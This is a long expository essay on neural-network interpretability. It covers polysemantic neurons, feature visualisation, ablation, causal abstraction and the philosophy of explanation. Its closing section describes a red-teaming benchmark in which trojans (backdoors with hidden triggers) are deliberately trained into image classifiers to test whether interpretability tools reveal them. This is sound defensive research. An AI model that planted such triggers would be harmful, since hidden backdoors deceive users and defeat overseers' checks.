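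He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, and reports that neurons in the smaller networks cover broader categories, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network has a neuron for each kind. On the superposition account, we would expect the smaller networks to combine more unrelated things instead. Comparing sizes is a more direct test, but it depends on telling a broad category from a mixture. If a small network had one neuron for cats and cars, someone would count it as a mixture unless they had thought of the V shape, which would make it a broad category.

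### How loose is "one main job"?

In a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an openly available language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative end of a neuron's range) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. Counting poles separately is reasonable if the network uses both ends, but a neuron with one job at each end then counts as two successes.

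The 2023 project on GPT-2 XL found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 90%, because the two come from different networks and use different standards. Hindustan Times reports a better comparison, in which Cammarata used modern AI tools to look again at a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL. Cammarata now thinks that about 70% have one main meaning, with a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. But the earlier project scored labels by how well they predicted activations, and a neuron's label can predict badly even when a careful reader finds one main meaning.

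Cammarata acknowledges how much his percentages depend on the threshold. One neuron activates strongly for text about the Titanic and weakly for text about other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Whether this is one job depends on how weak an activation can be and still count, and on how different two topics must be to count separately. Some of the neuron's activations seemed unrelated but turned out to occur just before the word "boat", a pattern his tool had missed because it covered only the preceding text.

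Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, thinks this standard is too loose. According to IBTimes UK, he called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", and said several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. His view is understandable, because someone who knew only that a neuron detects "iy" would not expect it to respond to "do it yourself". For predicting its responses, the neuron therefore has at least two meanings, regardless of how they arose.

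Cammarata replies in advance that what counts as one thing matters little, and that the important question is why things share a neuron. This is fair if the question is whether networks combine things arbitrarily, but it makes the 90% figure less relevant. A more relevant experiment would be to tell people a neuron's main meaning and ask them to pick its other response from a list of five, with the four wrong answers taken from other neurons. People should be right about 20% of the time if the combinations are arbitrary, and much more often if the combinations follow relations that people recognise. This experiment also doesn't require anyone to decide how many meanings the neuron has.

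Nanda also objects that knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't show what a combination of them does, even if every neuron has one meaning. Hindustan Times gives the example of a neuron for pointed objects, which could be part of a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks.

### Three studies in November

On 10 November 2026, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, published *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the technical companion to the essay. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which divides many of its neurons into groups called experts and uses only some of them for each token (a word or part of a word). They report that neurons have most of their influence when strongly active. Silencing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations for each token raised the model's loss, a measure of its prediction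 error, by only 2.9%.

Tigges and colleagues then traced which earlier neurons drive a neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into "modes". Most neurons had a single mode or one that mattered far more than the rest. This is a better basis for counting meanings than similarity between texts, because inputs that the network processes in the same way belong together. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, which is more cautious than the essay's title.

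One neuron they describe responds to Colorado and has a rare second mode for tornadoes. From the names alone, someone could connect the two through the weather or through the letters "ado". The neuron might then also respond to "hailstorm" in the first case, or to "avocado" in the second. Both links are plausible after the fact, and only testing new inputs or examining the circuit could show whether either is right.

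The paper does test descriptions on new inputs. An AI model given only a neuron's description could distinguish passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. It could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. These results are useful, but random text is an easy comparison. The description "ships" would separate passages about the Titanic from random passages nearly as well as "the Titanic" would. In a harder test, Tigges and colleagues silenced a neuron, replaced its strong activations with values predicted from its description, and reversed 73% of the damage that could be reversed. A roughly correct but overly broad description should do worse on this test, because it would predict activity in the wrong places.

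*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a small, unreviewed study on the forum LessWrong, tested whether the sparsity result holds for other models. It measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needed per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Explaining a single prediction would therefore involve about twenty times as many active neurons in the largest model as in the smallest.

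For the model Goodfire tested, inneratom-ai puts the share of active neurons kept at about 18%, counting an always-on expert that the companion paper had left untouched. Neither study's sparsity figures measure how many meanings a neuron has, because a neuron can be active on very few tokens and still respond to two unrelated things. The group says it will next run a labelling study to test the 90% claim.

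In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) focus on what a neuron contributes to the output rather than what makes it fire. Their example is a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active for prompts about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the author of the fourth Gospel. The tool is called John the Ripper, and in both cases the neuron makes the word "John" more likely. An automated description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

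Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. In the two-neuron example, neuron 1 contributes to the readings for both "cat" and "car" whenever it is active, and neuron 2 corrects the error. If language models relied heavily on such arrangements, Shone and Dunlap should have found double contributions more often. The result is some evidence against superposition as the usual explanation, although people still have to judge which concepts are unrelated.

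All three studies concern language models, so none of them tests 4e:55. They make it more believable that a hidden connection exists, but not that the connection is a V.

### Telling the labels apart

The labels for 4e:55 disagree about specific kinds of picture:

| Picture | "Cat or car" predicts | "V shape" predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed cat's face, car front seen at an angle | Active | Active |
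| Pool-table corner, bullet-train nose, V-shaped flame | Inactive | Active |
| Cat curled up asleep, car seen squarely from the side | Active | Inactive |
| Snail's shell | Inactive | Inactive |

The published examples favour the V shape in the second row. The pool table is weaker evidence if someone found it by searching through photographs that activate the neuron than if they predicted the response and then measured it, because such a search leaves out the Vs that don't activate it. The press accounts describe no examples from the third row, which would show whether a cat or car without the V still activates the neuron.

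The unit could also respond to both the V and the category. For example, its average activation might be 10 for cats and cars with a V, 6 for other things with a V, 4 for cats and cars without one, and 0 for everything else. The V would then add 6 whether or not the image showed a cat or car, and being a cat or car would add 4 with or without the V, so neither label would be right by itself. This is one way to make sense of the October revision. To run the experiment, researchers could edit photographs, rounding off a cat's outline while keeping its eyes and fur, or draw a plain V on a grey background.

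They would also have to decide beforehand how strong a response counts. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) proposes that a reading of a neuron should state the population of inputs it covers, its unit and its resolution. That would improve on reports that the neuron "fires" for a pool table, which leave out whether it responds as strongly as it does to a cat. In Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’*, the neuroscientist Binxu Wang warns that calling a cell a "cat neuron" can be a trap, because researchers choose test images using their own visual intuitions and may miss what the cell responds to most. Someone who believes the neuron responds to Vs will tend to think of objects with Vs in them, so part of the test set should be chosen at random.

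Random photographs also make it possible to score the rival labels on the same data. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the neuron is active on 100 of 10,000 photographs:

| Label | Photographs that fit | Of these, active | Share of active photographs that fit | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat or car | 300 | 70 | 70% | 0.21 |
| V shape anywhere in the picture | 2,000 | 95 | 95% | 0.05 |
| Large V formed by the main object | 200 | 80 | 80% | 0.36 |

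"V shape" fits nearly everything that activates the neuron, but it has the lowest IoU because it also fits collars, rooftops and mountains, which don't activate it. A more exact version of the label scores higher than "cat or car". The order might be different with real numbers, which nobody appears to have published for this neuron. Whoever does the scoring should settle the wording of each label first, because it is tempting to widen "V" for a picture that activates the neuron and narrow it for one that doesn't.

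A list of meanings needs a different restriction, because one can add an entry for every exception. "Cat's face, cat's leg, fox's face, car front, pool-table corner or bullet train" could score very well on the photographs that suggested it but would miss the V-shaped flames in new ones. If a list predicted the neuron's responses to new photographs better than any single shape did, and each entry improved the predictions enough to justify its place, that would be good evidence that the neuron has several meanings. Following the neuron through training, or tracing its connections, could then show whether those meanings are related.

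On current evidence, "cat or car" is too narrow a description, and there is no longer much reason to call the neuron an arbitrary mixture. "V shape" is the best short description so far, but the dobermann and the cat legs suggest that it will need rewording.

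## Does the image show what the network uses the unit for?

A better label for neuron 4e:55 would still describe only what makes the neuron fire. It wouldn't show what the network uses the neuron for, because that depends on the weights of later layers.

### Fur as evidence against cars

Suppose a small classifier has three hidden units, with activations $f$ for fur, $w$ for wheels and $h$ for dogs' heads. Each is 1 if the thing is in the picture and 0 if not. The classifier computes two scores:

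$$z_{\text{dog}} = 3h, \qquad z_{\text{car}} = 2w - 3f.$$

The fur unit's visualisation shows fur, every photograph that activates the unit contains fur, and the label "fur" has an IoU of 1. The network uses the unit only to lower the score for "car", through its single outgoing weight of −3, though most people would guess that it uses the unit to recognise dogs. For a photograph of a dog beside a wheel, the scores are 3 for "dog" and −1 for "car". If a researcher sets $f$ to 0, "dog" stays at 3 and "car" rises to 2.

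A researcher who runs this experiment could still misread it. When the classifier turns the scores into probabilities, silencing the fur unit lowers the probability of "dog" from 98% to 73%, because the score for "car" rises. So the unit helps the classifier answer "dog" here, but only by lowering the score for "car". If the classifier also had a category for wolves, the unit would not help it tell them from dogs.

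A feature visualisation can't show any of this, because the search that produces it doesn't use the weights above the unit. If someone changed the −3 to +3, or deleted the later layers, the same search from the same starting noise would produce the same image.

An image optimised for the "car" score depends on the later weights, and the image that minimises this score would contain fur. The fur is a useful hint, but it doesn't identify the hidden unit responsible.

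Real networks also use units as evidence against things. *Zoom In* describes a circuit in InceptionV1 with separate pathways for dog heads facing left and right. The pathways inhibit each other before later units combine them. The visualisation of a unit for left-facing heads may show the head without showing that the unit inhibits the units for right-facing heads.

### Labels based on effects

In a language model, researchers can describe a unit's effects by the words it makes more likely. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) compares such descriptions with the usual ones, which are based on inputs that activate the unit. One unit in the paper is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition, but it makes words about war more likely. Either description alone would be misleading, but together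 they suggest that the unit helps produce phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war".

They tried two ways of finding the words a unit promotes. One applies the model's output weights to the unit's direction and lists the words with the highest and lowest scores. The other fixes the unit's activation at a high value and records which words' scores change most. A language model then turns the list into a short description.

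The researchers tested each description in two ways. In the input test, a language model wrote five sentences that should activate the unit and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five activated the unit more on average. In the output test, they amplified the unit while the model continued openings such as "I think". A judge, also a language model, had to pick the resulting text out of three sets, so guessing would succeed a third of the time.

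For neurons in Llama-3.1 8B Instruct, descriptions based on activating inputs passed the input test 85.6% of the time, compared with 71.2% for descriptions based on the output weights. The descriptions based on output weights did better on the output test. For one group of sparse-autoencoder latents in Gemma-2 2B, they passed it 56.5% of the time, compared with 49.2% for those based on activating inputs. Descriptions that used both kinds of evidence generally did best.

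Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the output test fairly noisy. It also shares a weakness with feature visualisation, because an artificially high activation may have effects that ordinary activations don't. Still, the two tests measure different things, so a good score on one can't replace a score on the other. When the researchers compared 100 pairs of descriptions that had passed both tests, 41% were similar and 13% had no clear relation to each other.

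### Joining the image to attribution

Google's *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* combined both kinds of information in one display for InceptionV1. For a given photograph, it showed the most active channels, each represented by its feature visualisation instead of its number. It used these icons rather than words because words lose detail. For example, InceptionV1 has several floppy-ear detectors, which seem to respond to ears of different lengths and droopiness.

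Attribution then estimated how much channel $i$ contributed to the score for category $c$:

$$\text{contribution}_i = a_i \,\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial a_i}.$$

A channel's contribution to a class score is its activation multiplied by the rate at which the score rises with that activation. For the photograph of a dog beside a wheel, the fur unit contributes $1 \times (-3) = -3$ to "car" and nothing to "dog". A display that showed the fur icon with these two numbers would give the right impression. But the information about how the network uses the unit would come entirely from the numbers, which apply only to that photograph.

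One section of the article discusses whether to trust such displays, including whether a neuron means the same thing in different photographs and whether its visualisation conveys that meaning. In response, the article reports that the researchers had checked a range of natural examples and tried to produce varied images, but it acknowledges that some neurons mix things such as cats and cars.

The other concern is that the attribution formula treats the network as if it were linear. This is nearly true between adjacent layers, where the article considers attribution reliable. Over longer distances, the result can depend on the path by which the activations change. The article says this is not the main problem in the researchers' experience, but gives no measurements. It also proposes a demanding standard for displays, that they should not lead people to wrong conclusions about the model,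 even by implication.

### Seven kinds of evidence for curve detectors

The fullest case for an interpretation led by visualisation concerns ten neurons in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, argue that each of them detects curves at its own orientation. They claim that curves cause the activation rather than merely accompany the cause, that colour and texture make little difference, that the neurons have no other significant function, and that together they cover every orientation. *Zoom In* lists seven kinds of evidence:

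1. Feature visualisation reliably produces curves, even with a diversity term.
2. Natural examples show what happens below the maximum. For neuron 3b:379, moderate activations came from flawed or slightly rotated curves. The most negative values came from curves more than 45 degrees away from the preferred orientation, which an image of the maximum can't show.
3. Drawn curves allow researchers to vary one property at a time. Some simple drawings raised the activation 24 standard deviations above its average. The drawings also revealed that tiny changes in angle or curvature can shift the activation by several standard deviations.
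4. Tuning experiments, in which the researchers rotated photographs, relate the neurons to one another. As one neuron's activation falls, that of the neuron for the next orientation rises.
5. The incoming weights show how a neuron computes its response. Simpler curve detectors in the layer below excite it at points along the curve, and those with the opposite orientation inhibit it.
6. The outgoing connections lead to units for circles, spirals and three-dimensional curvature. This is the most direct evidence about use.
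7. A hand-built replacement tests whether the account of the weights is complete enough to work. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021), in *Curve Circuits*, set the weights of artificial neurons by hand, and these responded to drawn curves much as the originals did across a range of radii and orientations.

Many of the photographs that most activate unit 3b:379 show clocks, so someone who saw only the top examples might have labelled it a clock detector. The researchers combined attribution with visualisation to make an image of what had contributed to the response in the layer below, and the image showed curves.

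The evidence that the neuron does nothing else is weaker. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand, without seeing their activations, into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images. The groups separated well by activation, but curves and imperfect curves accounted for only 55% of the neuron's expected activation over the whole dataset. The researchers explain the rest as labelling errors and misfires. They may be right, since attribution did reveal faint curves that Cammarata had missed. But relabelling images using the neuron's own attributions makes the labels a less independent check. *Zoom In* concedes that a rare or weak second function remains possible.

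The ten neurons may also not be the right thing to study, since they do not cover every orientation. Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders to find more curve detectors in InceptionV1 that fill gaps like these, and found that some neurons that had seemed uninterpretable help to represent them. An account of how later layers use curves would have to include these additional detectors.

Even so, the case is strong, because the kinds of evidence have different weaknesses. A misleading image prior might explain the visualisations, but not the pattern in the weights. Curves are an easy subject, though, because they are simple to draw and only a few layers separate these neurons from the pixels. The researchers still spent months on a study they had expected to take a week. For a dog-head unit, *Zoom In* suggests making test pictures with a 3D model, but acknowledges that some of the methods then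 take a lot of effort.

### What ablation can miss

Outgoing weights show where a unit's activation goes. Ablation measures how much that activation affects the output, by replacing it with a fixed value and running the network again. The fixed value is usually zero or the unit's average activation, and the choice changes the result. Setting the fur unit to zero raises the "car" score by 3 for furry pictures and doesn't change it for other pictures. If the unit's average activation is 0.2, setting it to the average raises the score by 2.4 for furry pictures and lowers it by 0.6 for other pictures.

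Ablation can also miss a unit that matters. Suppose two units both respond to fur, and a later unit is active if either of them is. Silencing only one of them doesn't change the later unit's response to fur, because the other is enough to activate it. A researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither had any effect. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and describes it as common in neural networks.

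The opposite experiment starts with a picture without fur and switches on P alone or Q alone. It finds both units, because the later unit becomes active each time. But if the later unit needs both P and Q, switching on only one has no effect, though silencing either does. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) credits this pattern to Heimersheim and Nanda (2024). A researcher who doesn't know how the units combine should therefore run both experiments.

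### When a simple model counts as an interpretation

In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) count a simple algorithm as a faithful interpretation of a network only if interventions on the algorithm have the same effects as the matching interventions on the network.

Write $N$ for the network and $M$ for the simple model. An intervention $i$ fixes some of the network's variables at chosen values, and $\mathrm{Solve}(N_i)$ is the set of values that all its variables then take. The function $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the simple model, for instance from "$f = 1$" to "fur is present", and $\omega$ translates the interventions. The simple model is an exact match if

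$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Solve}(N_i)\big) = \mathrm{Solve}\big(M_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention $i$ in an agreed set. Choosing an input counts as an intervention, so $M$ must also be right about ordinary pictures.

Suppose the small classifier outputs "car" whenever $z_{\text{car}}$ is above 0. One simple model of it is "car if there is a wheel and no fur", and another is "car if there is a wheel". If no photograph contains both fur and a wheel, the two models give the same output on every photograph. An interchange intervention can distinguish them. The researcher runs the network on a picture of a car, but replaces the fur unit's activation with its activation on a picture of a rug. The "car" score drops from 2 to −1, so the network no longer outputs "car". The same change alters the output of only the first simple model, so the second is wrong. A model's interchange intervention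 accuracy is the share of such swaps on which its output matches the network's.

A feature visualisation cannot meet this condition. It consists of a picture, perhaps with the activation that the picture produces. Suppose a rule turned these into a model of how the network uses the unit. A second network, identical except that the fur unit's outgoing weight is +3, would have the same visualisation and activation for that unit, so the rule would give the same model for both networks. But if a researcher switches on the fur unit for a picture of an empty road, the first network outputs "no car" and the second outputs "car". The rule must therefore be wrong about at least one of them. More images of the unit would not help, because they would also be the same for both networks.

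The image can still suggest part of the translation $\tau$ by giving a first idea of what the unit's activation stands for. The translation needs limits, because a sufficiently complicated one could itself perform most of the algorithm's computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* cites a finding by Sutter and colleagues (2025) that methods based on causal abstraction can produce explanations even for random networks.

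### Thousands of explanations for one small network

More than one explanation may pass such tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to check candidate explanations exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, A and B, is 1. A network could do this by checking for "A or B, but not both", or for "A without B, or B without A". Both methods give the same answers through different intermediate steps.

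The researchers first looked for circuits that gave the right answers with the rest of the network removed, and then for logic gates that fitted the activations of the neurons in each circuit. They found 85 perfect circuits, with an average of about 536 interpretations each. They also started from two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network that matched the algorithms' steps. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

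The explanations probably disagree less than the count suggests, because two circuits can differ by as little as one connection. XOR is also an easy task, with only four input combinations apart from added noise. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell, at least up to four gates. But larger networks had more explanations, and none of the networks in their main experiments had exactly one circuit interpretation. In a bigger network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

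Méloux and colleagues accept that large models may behave differently, and later evidence is mixed. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset of selected groups of neurons in pretrained language models and reports that alternative circuits are common when a model's confidence in its answer is low and less common when it is high. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) cites a study in which structurally different circuits carried out the same computation, but finds that the circuits it examines are not interchangeable.

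### Narrowing the choice

Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, and they doubt that an explanation should be rejected because it uses one more neuron than an entirely different one. They think a more promising approach is to use stricter forms of causal abstraction, which require an explanation to account for the whole network and justify whatever it leaves out.

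*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends asking more of the network when several pathways are each sufficient. In the example of P and Q, "the later unit uses P" and "the later unit uses Q" are equally simple, and both correctly predict its response to every picture. Interventions separate them from the right answer. For a picture with fur, the later unit's activation would be:

| Explanation | P silenced | Q silenced | Both silenced |
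|---|---|---|---|
| Uses P only | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses Q only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Some other unit is responsible | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Silencing the units one at a time rules out the first two explanations. Silencing both is necessary to rule out the last.

This reply works well for a short list of candidates, but the number of possible experiments grows quickly. Unit 143's layer has 512 channels, which form 130,816 pairs. A computer could test all the pairs on a modest set of photographs, but testing every group of every size would be impossible. Researchers therefore have to choose which units to silence together. Feature visualisations can help, since two units whose images both show fur are good candidates for having the same function.

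## Must an interpretation be true, or is it enough that it is useful?

Researchers who silence units and swap activations are trying to rule out false accounts of a network, and they assume that a false account is a failed interpretation. Philosophers of science have reason to question this assumption, because physicists and economists rely on models they know to be partly false. If a simplified account of a gas can help someone understand gases, a simplified picture of what a unit responds to might help someone understand the unit.

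### Making an explanation understandable

*What is Interpretability?* (Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher, 2020) argues that neural networks already have explanations. On the oldest of the four accounts of explanation it considers, to explain an event is to deduce it from the facts of the case and a law, or something like one. For unit 143, the "law" is the function defined by the network's weights, the facts are a photograph's pixel values, and the activation follows by arithmetic. Nobody could keep the whole deduction in mind, but Erasmus and colleagues hold that complexity only makes an explanation harder to understand and doesn't stop it from being an explanation.

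On their view, people interpret an explanation by turning it into another that is easier to understand. The new explanation may approximate the original or cover fewer cases. They give the example of a network that has learned to output the absolute value of a number. The full explanation uses the function $|x|$, but someone who only wants to explain the outputs for positive inputs can use the simpler function $x$, which is exact for those inputs.

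The unit that responds to fur or wheels, $\max(3x_1, 2x_2)$, can be simplified in the same way. "The activation is three times the amount of fur" is exactly right for every picture without a wheel, and a feature visualisation that contains only fur could suggest it. Erasmus and colleagues count visualising feature detectors as local, approximate interpretation, in so far as it produces more understandable explanations. An image alone doesn't meet that condition, because someone has to turn it into a statement from which the activation roughly follows. Someone who replaces $|x|$ with $x$ also knows that the replacement is meant for positive inputs, but a viewer can't tell from a picture of fur that the statement may fail for photographs with wheels.

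On this account, making an interpretation more accurate also makes it harder to understand. A decision tree can approximate a network arbitrarily closely, but accurate trees for useful networks tend to be so large that much of the gain in understanding is lost. Adding minimum images and middling photographs to a feature visualisation probably makes it harder to understand too, though a page of pictures is still much easier to take in than a unit's weights.

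### Understanding without a true explanation

In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Páez (2020) argues that deep networks do not have explanations in the traditional sense. Philosophers have usually required an explanation to be true, since otherwise Ptolemy's astronomy, with the earth at the centre, would explain the motions of the planets. Páez believes nobody can meet this requirement for a deep network, because its functions are too complicated and nobody can trace its failures to particular causal paths in the hidden layers. He proposes that researchers aim instead for understanding, which many philosophers think can involve some falsehood.

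The impossibility claim seems too strong for single units, since Cammarata and colleagues traced how curve detectors compute their responses and built working replacements by hand. But the case for aiming at understanding doesn't depend on that claim.

Páez compares interpretations to subway maps. A subway map distorts the distances between stations and the routes of the tunnels, but it must show the right lines, stations and intersections. This makes it useful for working out where to change trains, but unreliable for deciding whether to walk.

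The tiling and odd colours in a feature visualisation may be like the distorted distances, which do no harm if viewers know to ignore them. The things that raise the activation are more like the stations. The first image for unit 143, which suggested dogs' heads, showed some of these things incorrectly.

Páez takes the phrase "true enough" from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. A model is true enough if it is approximately true, if it departs from the truth in irrelevant ways, or if it fails only in cases that nobody cares about, which in Elgin's example are those at the limit. Feature visualisations tend to have the opposite fault, because they are most reliable at extremely high activations, but people want to use them for ordinary photographs.

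Páez accepts some helpful falsehoods, but he wants an interpretative model to be as faithful as possible, to have its limitations stated openly, and to be easy for its intended users to understand. He is also wary of methods that only relate inputs to outputs. Someone who changes the inputs and watches the outputs can generalise from the cases they have tried, but to reason about untried cases they need some grasp of how the parts of the system depend on one another. Páez adds that such methods are more likely to be fitted to users' expectations, and so to oversimplify. Both concerns apply to feature visualisation. The search uses the network's weights to calculate the gradient, but the finished image does not describe them, and the method's developers kept changes that made its images easier to recognise.

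### What an idealisation has to get right

Some critics say that methods for explaining a network after the fact provide only rationalisations. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding". Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, reconstructs the objection as an argument about the simple models that these methods build. Because these models compute a different function from the network's and sometimes make different predictions, the critics conclude that the models probably can't provide much understanding.

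Fleisher rejects the last step, because the same things are true of idealised models in science, and philosophers largely agree that those can provide genuine understanding. He describes a classifier that could tell wolves from huskies. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to a classifier's behaviour near one input, revealed that this classifier was relying on snow in the background. The linear model's structure was nothing like the network's, but it correctly identified the reliance on snow, which was what a developer needed to know.

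On his account, an explanation contains information about causal patterns, and a person understands why something happened if they accept such an explanation and can use the information in it. A causal pattern exists if changing one variable, and nothing else, changes another variable in a particular way across a range of circumstances. He offers this only as a sufficient condition, and understanding comes in degrees.

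This standard gives an unexpected verdict on the three units that shared a visualisation. The table shows how their activations change when someone adds fur or a wheel to a picture:

| Change to the picture | $3x_1$ | $\max(3x_1,\, 2x_2)$ | $3x_1 - 2x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add fur, no wheel present | +3 | +3 | +3 |
| Add fur, wheel present | +3 | +1 | +3 |
| Add a wheel, no fur present | 0 | +2 | −2 |
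| Add a wheel, fur present | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Adding fur always raises the activation of all three units. That is a true causal claim, and someone who could use it would have some understanding of each unit. Geirhos and colleagues are still right that the image isn't enough to tell the units apart. It supports a true claim about the effect of fur but shows nothing about wheels.

The account also suggests a defence of unnatural images. An image of nothing but fur is unrealistic, as is a frictionless surface, but both can isolate a single factor. Physicists who ignore friction, however, know that they are ignoring it. Knoks and Raleigh, in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, agree with Fleisher that simplified models can in principle help people understand a network, but they point out that researchers don't know how the network turns its input into its output. Researchers therefore can't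 tell what a simplification omits or when the omission will matter, and if they have seen only the image of fur, they have no reason to worry about wheels.

*SIDEs* (2024) examines what separates a good idealisation from a deceptive one. The ideal gas law is false of real gases but useful. In 2021 the Dutch health institute RIVM built a model of nitrogen pollution. To save computation, the model assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while letting nitrogen from farms spread much further. RIVM later removed the 5 km limit because it shifted too much of the blame from highways to farms. Both models contain falsehoods, so the Dutch model can't have been unacceptable just because it contained one.

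One difference is that the limit on road pollution distorted the comparison that people used the model to make. An image prior can do the same. The prior that gave the image $(12, 1)$ for a unit with weights $(3, 4)$ made the unit look more sensitive to shading than to stripes, though it is more sensitive to stripes. A prior that shrank shading and stripes by the same factor would be no more realistic, but it would preserve the comparison.

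### Stricter conditions

Philosophers call a theory of explanation non-pragmatic if it defines an explanation as the correct answer to a question, whoever is asking. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) concludes that a visualisation isn't an explanation under such a theory. It favours a pragmatic theory, which defines an explanation as a good answer for a particular audience, because explanations of AI have little point if users can't understand them. It also acknowledges that it is difficult to stop "good" from meaning whatever the audience likes.

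*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* takes a much stricter position. It requires explanations to be causal and falsifiable, and it distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which also concerns the steps that lead to them. The claim that a counting network sorts its list may be behaviourally faithful but not explanatorily faithful. A feature visualisation contains no steps, so a description based on it can be behaviourally faithful at best. The visualisation could still contribute to an explanatorily faithful account by suggesting what one variable stands for.

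The companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), is about how to choose between competing explanations. It collects criteria, or "explanatory virtues", from four traditions in the philosophy of science and applies them to four methods, including sparse autoencoders and causal circuit analysis. It finds that current methods often neglect simplicity, unification, co-explanation and general principles.

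Two of these virtues help explain why the V shape is an appealing label for neuron 4e:55. One short description unifies cats, cars, pool tables and bullet trains, which "cat or car" does not. But a virtue is a reason to prefer one explanation over another when both fit the evidence. A looser label that included every collar and rooftop would be just as simple and unified, but it would be wrong about most of the pictures it covered.

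### Can looking at images count as evidence?

An image can suggest a claim that is true enough while giving little reason to believe it. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, argue that the field relied too heavily on intuitions from individual examples, and that this caused illusory progress. They use saliency maps and studies of single neurons as case studies. They want researchers to use intuitions only as a starting point for hypotheses that a test could refute.

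The claim "Unit 143 has something to do with dogs" is compatible with almost any result. A more useful hypothesis would be that covering the fur in a photograph halves the unit's activation, while covering the eyes lowers it by less than a tenth. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) sets similar requirements for claims that people use to debug a network: a stable causal unit, predictable effects from interventions, and clear criteria for success or failure. It judges that causal and mechanistic research comes closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard than older work, but that structural limitations still make this research's claims hard to falsify.

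*"I know it when I see it". Visualization and Intuitive Interpretability* (2017) questions the intuitions people use to judge whether a model is interpretable. People who say they know an interpretable model when they see one depend on a visualisation, and the paper argues that any visualisation of a machine learning model involves two levels of interpretation before anyone looks at it. Feature visualisation involves such prior decisions, since someone has to choose which unit or direction to maximise and which image prior to use. A viewer who feels that they are just seeing what the unit responds to is also seeing the results of those choices.

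When Borowski and colleagues asked participants to rate how intuitive a channel's visualisations seemed, given photographs that strongly activate the same channel, the ratings varied widely. After the main experiment, the average rating had risen significantly for only one of the three channels, and only slightly. In conversation, participants said they found some images intuitive but couldn't connect others with any concept they understood.

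*Zoom In* defends observation by comparing the study of neurons and circuits to early microscopy, when people discovered cells by looking at them, without statistics. On this view, researchers in a young science have to find out what there is before they can decide what to measure. The essay also maintains that claims about circuits are falsifiable, since someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. This brings its position closer to that of Leavitt and Morcos, who also accept observation as a starting point. They differ on how much observation can establish before anyone runs a test.

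The history of neuron 4e:55 is a reason for caution on that point. People arrived at "cat or car" by observation, and for years observation didn't reveal the mistake. Observation also led to the V shape, so it is clearly worth doing. But the pool table and the bullet train are better evidence for the V than how easily someone can now see it in the original images.

Early microscope lenses added coloured fringes to whatever people viewed through them, and a careful user could learn to recognise the fringes by looking at familiar objects. Researchers can check an interpretability method similarly, by applying it to a network whose workings they already know.

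### Planting a fault and looking for it

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper and colleagues (2023) did this with trojans. A trojan is a fault that someone deliberately trains into a network, so that a particular trigger in the input causes a particular wrong answer. Their benchmark contains 12 trojans of three types, all with triggers that people can recognise. They judge a tool by whether it helps people discover the trojans.

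People often justify interpretability tools by saying that they will reveal how a model behaves in unfamiliar conditions, but the tools have found few previously unknown bugs. Casper and colleagues blame this partly on the tools' dependence on a dataset. Feature synthesis, which includes feature visualisation, doesn't need a dataset because it generates its own images.

Suppose a trojan makes a classifier label any picture containing a blue clover leaf "goldfish". If no photograph in the researcher's collection contains such a leaf, the natural examples for "goldfish" will all be ordinary goldfish, and the classifier's accuracy on the collection will not reveal the fault. A search for an image that maximises the "goldfish" score could still produce blue clover, because blue clover raises the score.

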